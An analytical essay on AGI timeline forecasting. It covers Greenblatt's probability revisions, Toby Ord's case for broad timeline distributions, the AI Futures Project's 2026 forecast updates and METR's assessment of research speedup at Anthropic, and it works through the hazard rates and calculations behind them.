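Greenblatt mainly argued that powerful AI by early 2027 required progress far above trend. METR's trend implied an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating all research engineering. METR measured a horizon that long in May, more than seven months early, so this part of his forecast was too cautious. But he also expected delays that the trend doesn't capture. Full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks, and he thought powerful AI might take another one to four years after that.

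A breakthrough could have changed this. Greenblatt estimated that trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI happen about once every ten years, at least for automating software engineering. At that rate, the chance of at least one between November 2025 and April 2027 was 13%, and it would also have had to come early enough and be large enough to do so. His 6% was therefore not especially low. He had already raised it somewhat out of respect for people who expected powerful AI sooner, including Amodei.

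If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance gets a logarithmic score of −0.69, and one who gave it 6% gets −0.06. Someone who had trusted both equally should then put 65% on the 6% forecaster being the better one, so a missed date would count against Anthropic's view, but not decisively. If powerful AI has arrived, the scores are −0.69 and −2.81, and the same person should put 89% on the 50% forecaster.

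### Three forecasts for the same date

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. He has revised this twice, in Redwood Research posts from August 2025 and April 2026.

| Forecast made | Chance before 2029 | Years left | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 4.0 | 6.9% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 3.4 | 4.7% |
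| April 2026 | about 26% | 2.7 | 10.4% |

The August revision followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Greenblatt had thought companies might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but they had not come close. He now expected a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability to take about four more years. Automating research engineering would take perhaps another two years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. These estimates put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. He gave a 45% chance of full automation by the start of 2033, down from 50%.

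Greenblatt's revision almost entirely affected the near term. Assuming AI had not automated research by 2029, his original forecast gave it a 33% chance of doing so in the following four years, and the new one gave 35%. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt's reversal eight months later gives this objection some support.

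In November 2025, Greenblatt wrote that during 2026 he would probably move his dates later. A sound forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise, as long as the possible rise is large enough to balance the likely fall. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% probability and sees an 80% chance that the coming year's evidence will lower this to 11% and a 20% chance that it will raise it to 31%. The average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 15%, so the forecaster has no reason to lower the forecast now.

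The less likely case happened. Several consecutive models from Anthropic and OpenAI exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and AI did much better than he had predicted on long software tasks with easily checked results. He also concluded that better software around the models could considerably improve their performance.

### Yearly hazard rates

In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to dismiss everyone who programs or does AI research than to go back to using 2020's AI. This milestone is a little easier to reach than full automation, because dismissing those people could still slow the company down noticeably. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an AI-generated summary of his post, lists his probabilities as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. His own text includes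 the 30% figure and a median of early 2031.

The hazard rate for 2027 is the 12% chance that parity arrives that year divided by the 93% chance that it has not arrived before then.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival before it | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 7% | 100% | 9% |
| 2027 | 12% | 93% | 13% |
| 2028 | 11% | 81% | 14% |
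| 2029 to early 2031 | 20% | 70% | about 14% |

The hazard rate rises and then levels off, but the probability per year falls after 2027, from 12 percentage points to 11 and then to about 9. Greenblatt's most likely year is therefore about four years before his median. His figures don't cover the years after 2031. If the hazard rate stayed at 14%, the 90th percentile would be around 2041. If it fell to 7%, the 90th percentile would be around 2053. The median would be the same in both cases.

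Greenblatt's medians for broader milestones were later. His median was late 2034 for AI worth more than all the people who fight wars or who build and maintain the AI supply chain, including mining and manufacturing. His median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was about 3.5 years after his median for AI R&D parity, which also puts it in 2034. Ajeya Cotra's medians for two comparable milestones, AI research and AI production, were early 2030 and mid-2032.

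### Why progress may come in bursts

The rapid scaling of reinforcement learning can end abruptly. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning, and that amount grows 20-fold a year while the total grows fourfold. After two years, reinforcement learning's share is 25%. In the third year, the amount can grow at most 16-fold, even if the company uses all its training computation for reinforcement learning. After that, it can grow no faster than the total.

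In August 2025, Greenblatt thought the year's faster progress might have been a one-time gain of this kind, which arrived with OpenAI's o3 model. He expected slightly slower progress in 2026, but by April 2026 he expected that year's progress to be faster than 2025's. Such growth must end, but we can't infer from this which year it will end in.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, advances in steps. If training computation grows fourfold a year and a company starts a major new run every two years, each run is 16 times as large as the last. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, but in April 2026 he expected training runs to grow substantially that year. He also thought that AI's judgement improves mainly through pretraining, which progresses two to three times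 more slowly than AI as a whole. A large run could therefore remove an obstacle that years of reinforcement learning had not. However, companies usually need time to make good use of a large advance, so its effects are gradual.

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year. He argued that this growth could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that companies can spend. Five more years at that pace would multiply computation by about 1,000. Even if the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the average of the past decade, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $170 billion.

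Prices may not keep falling, either. Wiblin reports that renting one of Nvidia's 2022 chips cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December. The world's supply of AI computing power was tripling each year, but the number of machines that print chips was growing only 20% a year. In April, Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, and he saw early signs of this in shortages of memory chips.

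Progress also varies by the kind of task. If an AI can easily check its results, it can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until it passes them. Companies can use the same tests to train the AI on such tasks. Much of AI research is harder to check. When Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research task that others had already optimised heavily, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, far less than on the software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were bad at finding promising ideas.

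Trying again can't always make up for an AI's poor judgement. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that an AI always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle third.

A new paradigm (a different way of building or training AI) could arrive at any time. Greenblatt's rate of one large breakthrough every ten years implies a roughly constant chance each year, although only some breakthroughs would be enough to automate research. He suspected the rate might fall as the field grows, because any single discovery would matter less among many others.

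### How slower growth produces a long tail

In a simple model, the first tenfold increase in effective compute after 2026 has a 5% chance of being enough for the milestone. If it is not enough, the second has a 10% chance, and each later one has a 15% chance. A new paradigm adds a 2% chance every year. Effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030, then slows to 3.2-fold a year for two years and 1.8-fold a year after that.

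| Year | Growth in effective compute | Hazard rate | Probability of arrival that year | Same, if growth never slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10-fold | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2028 | 10-fold | 11.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2029 | 10-fold | 16.7% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| 2030 | 10-fold | 16.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2031 | 3.2-fold | 9.6% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 2032 | 3.2-fold | 9.6% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 2033 | 1.8-fold | 5.9% | 2.7% | 6.6% |

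The yearly probability peaks in 2029 and falls by half in 2031, when growth slows. The slowdown moves the median only from September 2031 to April 2032, because 43% of the probability comes before the slowdown. It moves the 90th percentile much further, from 2040 to 2058. The inputs are invented, so the dates have little value as forecasts.

Patel summarised the same argument by calling AGI timelines "very lognormal". He meant that the yearly chance of AGI would be high until about 2030 and much lower afterwards, because progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements. If AGI did not arrive during the period of fast growth, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

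A member of the AI Futures Project expected that another year of data would, on average, make the group more certain about the date of AC. But if the data suggested later dates, the group might become less certain, because slower growth would spread the same uncertainty over more years.

### Whether the yearly chance has to fall

AI itself could make up for slower growth in computing power. An *AI 2027* co-author answered Patel that superhuman coders would speed up algorithmic progress, so advances that seem likely in 2032 could come years earlier. If this speedup happens before 2030, the slower growth in computing power may never matter. The reply depends on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. Greenblatt estimates that even engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. The reply is therefore a better reason to expect rapid progress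 after coding is automated than to rule out a long wait until then.

AI companies' revenue could also postpone the slowdown. In July 2026, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to reach a combined annual revenue rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year, and he expected revenue growth to keep attracting investment in chips. In the model above, two more years of tenfold growth raise the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 from 53% to 60%. However, money cannot quickly remove the limits on chip manufacturing, so a later slowdown is more plausible than no slowdown.

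Growth in computing power matters less if the milestone requires an ability that scaling doesn't provide. Patel thought AI lacked one such ability, learning on the job as people do, and gave a 50% chance that AI would have it by 2032. Replying to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt said the difference was one of degree. He argued that current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best humans. Later events somewhat support Greenblatt's view, because AI agents became far more useful in late 2025 even though Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning.

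Greenblatt's exact probabilities deserve less trust than their general shape. He called his April forecasts unstable, and in the week before publishing them he had shifted them to moderately later dates. He still gave precise numbers because he thought rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly less accurate. Even if so, the one-percentage-point difference between 2027 and 2028 is too small to show which year is more likely.

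## Toby Ord's argument for broad distributions

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks people should stop arguing about whether AI will arrive soon or late and start planning for not knowing. He made this case in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay in a research organisation's newsletter. His argument has three premises:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people still disagree greatly about the date. They come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they bring.
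2. When two such people disagree, the other one sees things more clearly about half the time, so neither should treat the other's dates as almost impossible.
3. Many of these people already spread their own probability over a wide range of dates.

Ord concludes that everyone should have a broad distribution, with the early peak and long tail that most published forecasts share.

Ord illustrates the disagreement by contrasting Dario Amodei of Anthropic with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. To show that individual forecasts are wide too, Ord cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years long.

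Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The median wait is four times as long as the wait at the 10th percentile, but the wait at the 90th percentile is eight times as long as the median, so the distribution is too skewed to be lognormal, like Lifland's forecast for the automated coder (AC).

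Some readers objected that the definition is vague, and that AI might double the rate of progress years before it could take over the world. Ord accepted this but knew of no precise milestone that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have to prepare. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, for example, would depend heavily on the last 1%, which might include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal reasons.

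### Kokotajlo's curve by presidential term

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who most people would say expects AI soon. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's distribution for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord thinks that almost anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. A policymaker who understood the whole curve would instead conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when TED-AI would arrive. It could arrive anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside that range.

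Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. Conditioning on non-arrival gives the last two columns of the table.

| Presidential term | Probability | If no TED-AI by January 2029 | If no TED-AI by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |

The next term is the most likely one, but planning only for that term would ignore 65% of the probability. The long tail also matters more as time passes. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by January 2033, it probably won't arrive until after January 2037.

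The upper end of the interval is hard to reconcile with a forecast Kokotajlo had made three months earlier. A 90th percentile after 2050 means at least a 10% chance that TED-AI won't exist by then. But in the December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, he gave only a 6% chance that AGI wouldn't exist by 2050. The group uses "AGI" loosely for a set of milestones, so he may have been thinking of something easier than TED-AI. He may also have changed his mind.

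This small difference greatly affects the interval. If the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2050 were 6%, and the hazard rate were constant after January 2037, the 90th percentile would fall around 2045. Moving four percentage points of probability can therefore shorten the interval by five years or more, so the upper end is less reliable than the median.

By July 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved earlier. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord described it as a 10% chance within nine months, a median of four years and a 90% chance by 2040. The wait until the 90% point is still about 19 times the wait until the 10% point, which Ord counts as broad, though near the narrow end. For AC, the ratio in Kokotajlo's forecast a month later was only about nine. How well Kokotajlo's forecasts support Ord's third premise therefore depends on the milestone.

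The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, was nervous about relying on these long tails. The AI Futures Project had spent much more time modelling fast progress than slow progress, so its tails might reflect little more than a feeling that AI could take much longer. Kokotajlo's December forecast lends this suspicion some support because he had widened it by hand.

### How much weight to give other forecasters

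In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot. Ord writes that mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable choice for a forecaster.

The claim that the other expert is right half the time suggests weighting the two distributions equally in the mixture, but Ord's conclusion doesn't require giving the other expert that much weight. Suppose a forecaster has a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.7, and a rival has one with the same sigma and a median of 20 years. The table shows how the forecaster's distribution changes as the rival gets more weight.

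| Weight on the rival | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 1.8 years | 5 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 9 years | 36 years |

Giving the rival a 20% weight adds only one year to the median but more than doubles the 90th percentile, so a forecaster who thinks the rival is probably wrong can still need a distribution with a long tail.

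It is harder to decide who counts as a peer. The AI Futures Project chose not to defer to experts because they disagree with one another and most haven't thought deeply about the question. Answers to the AI Impacts surveys changed a lot with the wording of the questions, which supports that judgement. Ord would answer that relevant knowledge is widely scattered. Economists, for instance, have studied earlier waves of automation, and AI specialists are poorly placed to dismiss what they learned. This is a good reason to give economists' views some weight, but not to give every survey respondent as much weight as someone who has spent years on the problem.

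A mixture also makes sense only if everyone is forecasting the same event. Amodei's and Erdil's forecasts concern different milestones, so a mixture of them would be wide partly because the definitions differ. The three forecasts from 2023 don't have this problem because they are answers to the same question.

Even when forecasters agree on a milestone, some predict when AI *could* reach it and others when it *will*. Ord thinks there is at least a 10% chance that a global moratorium prevents AGI from arriving by 2040. If a forecaster ignores this possibility and gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2040, including a 10% chance of a moratorium lowers the figure to 81%, nearly doubling the chance of a later date. Wiblin defended forecasts of what is technically possible because they show how soon governments must decide whether to go ahead. Ord complained that such forecasts are hard to prove wrong,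 since the forecaster can always say that AI would have arrived on time if nobody had interfered.

### Forecasters who move together

Deferring to peers works best when they reach their conclusions separately. AI forecasters study many of the same benchmarks and read one another's work, so their mistakes are probably correlated. If $n$ forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

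$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

When forecasters rely on the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence for a narrow distribution, but this doesn't weaken Ord's argument for a broad one. If anything, a mixture of their forecasts is too narrow, because it includes their disagreements but not the mistakes they share. If they all extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon and that trend is misleading, the true date could lie far out in the tail of every forecast.

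Correlated forecasts are more of a problem for Ord's first premise. If forecasters stop disagreeing because they copy one another, his argument seems to allow a narrower distribution even though nobody has learned anything. One reader of the essay tries to limit this by publishing probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to others. After deferring, their distribution is a little wider and has a somewhat later median.

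Forecasters have repeatedly shifted their timelines together. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, expected dates moved earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, and moved later again during 2025. Wiblin writes that opinion had reversed again by the time he published his explanation of the later dates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin found the new evidence of faster progress less decisive than it first looked.

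These changes may have been reasonable responses to new models. But forecasters whose estimates move several years in one direction and then back within 18 months have reason to doubt that their intervals were wide enough, even if their peers' estimates all moved at the same time.

### Trends without a finish line

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 6 August 2026) lists 14 mistakes that Ord often sees. Several of its points concern extrapolation, and these support a wide distribution even for someone who ignores what other experts think.

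Ord argues that forecasters can often predict when AI will master a benchmark but not how many more benchmarks will follow. In image recognition, AI mastered handwritten digits, then colour photographs of objects, then harder sets of images. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, AI scores rose from a few per cent in late 2024 to nearly perfect by the end of 2025, but AI had yet to master much of mathematics. Ord used to feel that only a benchmark or so remained before AGI, but he now thinks there could be ten.

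METR's time horizon has a similar problem, since nobody knows which horizon would correspond to AGI. Some people expected a working day to be enough, and others a working week. But an AI that can complete eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a job by completing one such task every day.

This uncertainty affects dates less than one might expect. If the horizon doubles every four months, two people whose estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of 1,000 disagree by ten doublings, or 40 months. The gap grows to ten years only if each doubling takes a year. Uncertainty about the required horizon can therefore explain a spread of several years, but a tail lasting decades needs another explanation, such as slower growth or an ability that the horizon doesn't measure.

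Wiblin had a similar reaction in the 80,000 Hours interview. He could accept the argument that AGI might take until 2030, and could probably accept 2035, but he found it hard to believe that it would take until the 2040s. He said that even on conservative projections, companies would have 10,000 times as much computing power by 2040.

Ord replied, much as Patel had argued, that growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030. The chipmaker TSMC, for example, has been switching capacity from phone chips to AI chips, which it can't continue once all its capacity is devoted to AI. AI companies have also already used the books and scientific papers published up to 2025, and each year's new publications add little. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2035, he thinks that may mean AI needs a research breakthrough, which could take much longer.

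Recent progress may also be misleading because so much of it came from tasks that have easily checked answers and that an AI can practise cheaply. An AI learning to run a café in the same way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

### Precise curves or ranges of probabilities

Ord says "no idea when it will happen" is a pretty good summary of his forecast, yet he presents the forecast as a single curve with a definite median. One critic of AI forecasting models objects that such curves imply more knowledge than anyone has. If forecasters have no good reason to choose between a median of 40 and one of 50, the critic thinks they should keep the whole range from 40 to 50. They can still reject values that conflict with the evidence. For example, the critic considers a median of 2060 for AGI unreasonable.

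The result is an imprecise probability, which is a set of distributions rather than a single one. For example, the set might contain every lognormal with a sigma of 1 and a median between 8 and 16 years. The chance of arrival within five years is 32% with the 8-year median and 12% with the 16-year median, so the forecast is "12% to 32%". A forecaster who wanted one number could give these two curves equal weight and get 22%.

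The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose a project is worth starting only if the chance of arrival within five years is below 25%. It is worth starting under the single forecast of 22%. The range doesn't determine the choice, because only some of its curves put the chance below 25%. Someone who prefers ranges can reply that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but they still have to decide whether to start the project, so they need an additional rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

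The ends of the range are also hard to justify. A forecaster who can't choose between medians of 8 and 16 years may be equally unable to say why the range should run from 8 to 16 and not from 7 to 18. Ranges are also harder to score, since the logarithmic score requires a single probability.

A forecasting model's author defended precise distributions as a clear way to communicate the reasoning behind a belief. The critic appreciated the model's transparency but thought a range of distributions communicates an imprecise belief better. The dispute matters most when a decision depends on which distribution in the range is used and nobody can justify picking one over another. If every distribution in the range leads to the same choice, using a single one does little harm.

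### Projects that pay off late

In the Forethought essay, Ord warns policymakers against believing whichever plausible date they like just because the timing is uncertain. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt, even though the experts consider that outcome plausible too. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to disappear, since it will probably last until AI is about to transform the world, when only rushed and crude responses would be possible.

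Ord recommends hedging, which here means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge more, but that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far and started betting on an early date. One reader disagreed about the safety researchers, many of whom study problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). This reader had seen almost no reports explaining how anyone would solve those other problems if AI came soon.

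The world would also be different by the time of a late arrival. By 2035, the United States will have had at least one change of president, other companies may lead the field, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit today's leaders and to be more open to proposals that seem politically impossible now.

Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how to value slow projects. He used to think there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. A book needs about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Even if the book is worthless when AI comes first, it keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing it is therefore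 the better choice if, without that risk, it would be more than 1.25 times as valuable as the best project that has an immediate effect.

Someone with the "12% to 32%" forecast could use the same reasoning. Across that range, the book must be at least 1.1 to 1.5 times as valuable as the alternative to be worth choosing, so a book twice as valuable is the better choice on every curve. For a ten-year project, Ord's percentiles imply roughly a 43% chance that AI arrives first, which raises the threshold to about 1.8 times. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

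This calculation omits another reason to act quickly. Few people work on AI safety and governance today, so an extra person can probably achieve more now than later. Ord acknowledges that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

One reader used a broader version of this point to argue that most people should focus on early arrival. The reader agreed that distributions should be wide but thought that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, meaning that the same effort does more good if AI arrives then. Few people are doing this work, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. The reader also expected early arrival to be more dangerous, so the work could prevent more harm.

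The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If each project helps only in the case it is designed for, work on early arrival is then the better choice when it has more than four times the leverage of work on later arrival. The reader gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, and at 50% any advantage in leverage is enough. But the two forecasts are for different milestones, and AI could automate research well before it transforms the world.

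The reader also expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, but expects work aimed at late dates to help less if AI comes early. If the early-date work keeps half its value when AI comes late, and the late-date work is worthless when AI comes early, Ord's threshold falls from four times the leverage to about 1.3 times. Another reader doubts that focusing on early dates does so little harm, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify building the technology first.

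Leverage also depends on what other people do. If most people followed the advice to focus on early arrival, that work would become less neglected and slow projects would become more neglected. Ord proposes dividing the work among people so that someone prepares for each plausible period. A person who can influence policy this year should do that, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it.

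## The forecast revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, and each revision moved the dates earlier. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (AC) was late 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before.

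### The authors' medians since 2018

AI Futures Project has published a record of when Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expected AGI, which it defines as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In April, it reported that both forecasters' medians had moved earlier by about 1.5 years, so the last row of the table subtracts 1.5 years from the January figures.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
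|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo inferred his 2018 median from his Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance by 2040, and his 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not for TED-AI.

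Lifland at first forecast late dates, partly because he thought people who worked on AI safety were selected for believing in early ones. In 2022 he found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. His median kept moving earlier until April 2025. He then moved it later by four years, after he corrected the *AI 2027* models, saw evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and got the first results from the AI Futures Model.

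The gap between the two forecasters' medians narrowed from 31 years in 2021 to three years in April 2025. They had worked together for more than a year by then, and Kokotajlo credited an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic for his move to 2028. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached similar dates separately.

### April: faster time horizons

In April, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

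The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by mid-April was 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months if the old rate stays constant. The faster rate cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts it further, to just under 42. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than the combined reduction of 24 months because his full model also includes growth that speeds up.

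The new doubling time has much more evidence behind it than the new requirement. Opus 4.6 had already contributed to the faster trend, so lowering the requirement because of the same model risks counting the same evidence twice. Lowering it would be justified only if Kokotajlo saw an ability in Opus 4.6 that the time horizon doesn't measure.

The authors also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than they did. They argued that if nobody at those companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. The evidence is weak because many other researchers expect later dates.

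### August: coding uplift

The August update introduced a method that avoids the question of which time horizon an AC would need. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is $U_0$ today and $U_{AC}$ when AC arrives, and uplift minus 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\ \text{months}$$

The method subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help. The middle row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median inputs, and the other two show a faster and a slower case. All three rows use a target of 20 and start from mid-August 2026.

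| Uplift now | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Doublings needed | Wait for AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 months | 3.2 | 11 months | July 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 5.2 | 42 months | February 2030 |

The faster case brings AC forward by 10 months and the slower case delays it by 21. The number of doublings changes by exactly one in each direction, so the skew comes from multiplying that number by the time each doubling takes. The longer doubling time in the slower case applies to more doublings, while the shorter doubling time in the faster case applies to fewer.

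The target uplift matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only 3.5 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at AC, but the authors chose 20 because a company can use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

The present uplift is harder to estimate. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found values from 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April, the average was 4. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which includes work where AI helps less than it does with coding. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If 1.04 were correct and uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, AC would be 44 months away.

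Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which would mean doubling about every two months. But the second survey covered the Mythos preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. When the authors instead used the date when the trend would have reached the same level, they got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

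The two surveys are not very comparable. The 1.25 was a median among 30 employees who used Anthropic's coding tool most, and the 4 was a geometric mean. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a similar survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. A constant exaggeration might not affect the doubling time much, but one that grew between surveys would make it look too short.

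### Combining three methods

The third method extrapolates revenue. AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. They guessed what revenue a company would have when it reached AC and extended the trend to that level, expecting growth to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue would move the date by only 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, neither of which measures how well its AI can code.

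Each method sets the effective compute required for AC in a different way, and the AI Futures Model then calculates when a company will have that much. Each author weighted the three methods, and the overall forecast is a mixture of the three resulting distributions. Uplift got the most weight because it is clearer which uplift value corresponds to AC. Time horizons are easier to measure, and they test coding more directly than revenue does.

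All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods share the rest of the model, and the same people chose their inputs. They admitted that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift inputs. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three methods provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

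The authors' final forecasts for AC still differed a lot, especially about late dates.

| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead and Kokotajlo had the same 10th percentile, but their 90th percentiles were almost 20 years apart. Halstead thought growth in coding uplift might slow if AI's honesty and judgement improved more slowly than its technical skill. On the other hand, the model's figures for spending on computing power were from the previous December, and he had since come to expect higher spending.

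Lifland's distribution also changed unevenly. Between December 2025 and August 2026, his median wait for AC roughly halved, from about 6.5 years to 3.4, as did the wait until his 10th percentile, from about 18 months to 10. The wait until his 90th percentile fell only from 59 years to 44. Forecasters can learn a lot from a few months of good results about how soon AC could come, but much less about what happens if the current approach stops working.

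### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided the evidence that changed the forecasts most. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, and that they held about 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's AI but no payment.

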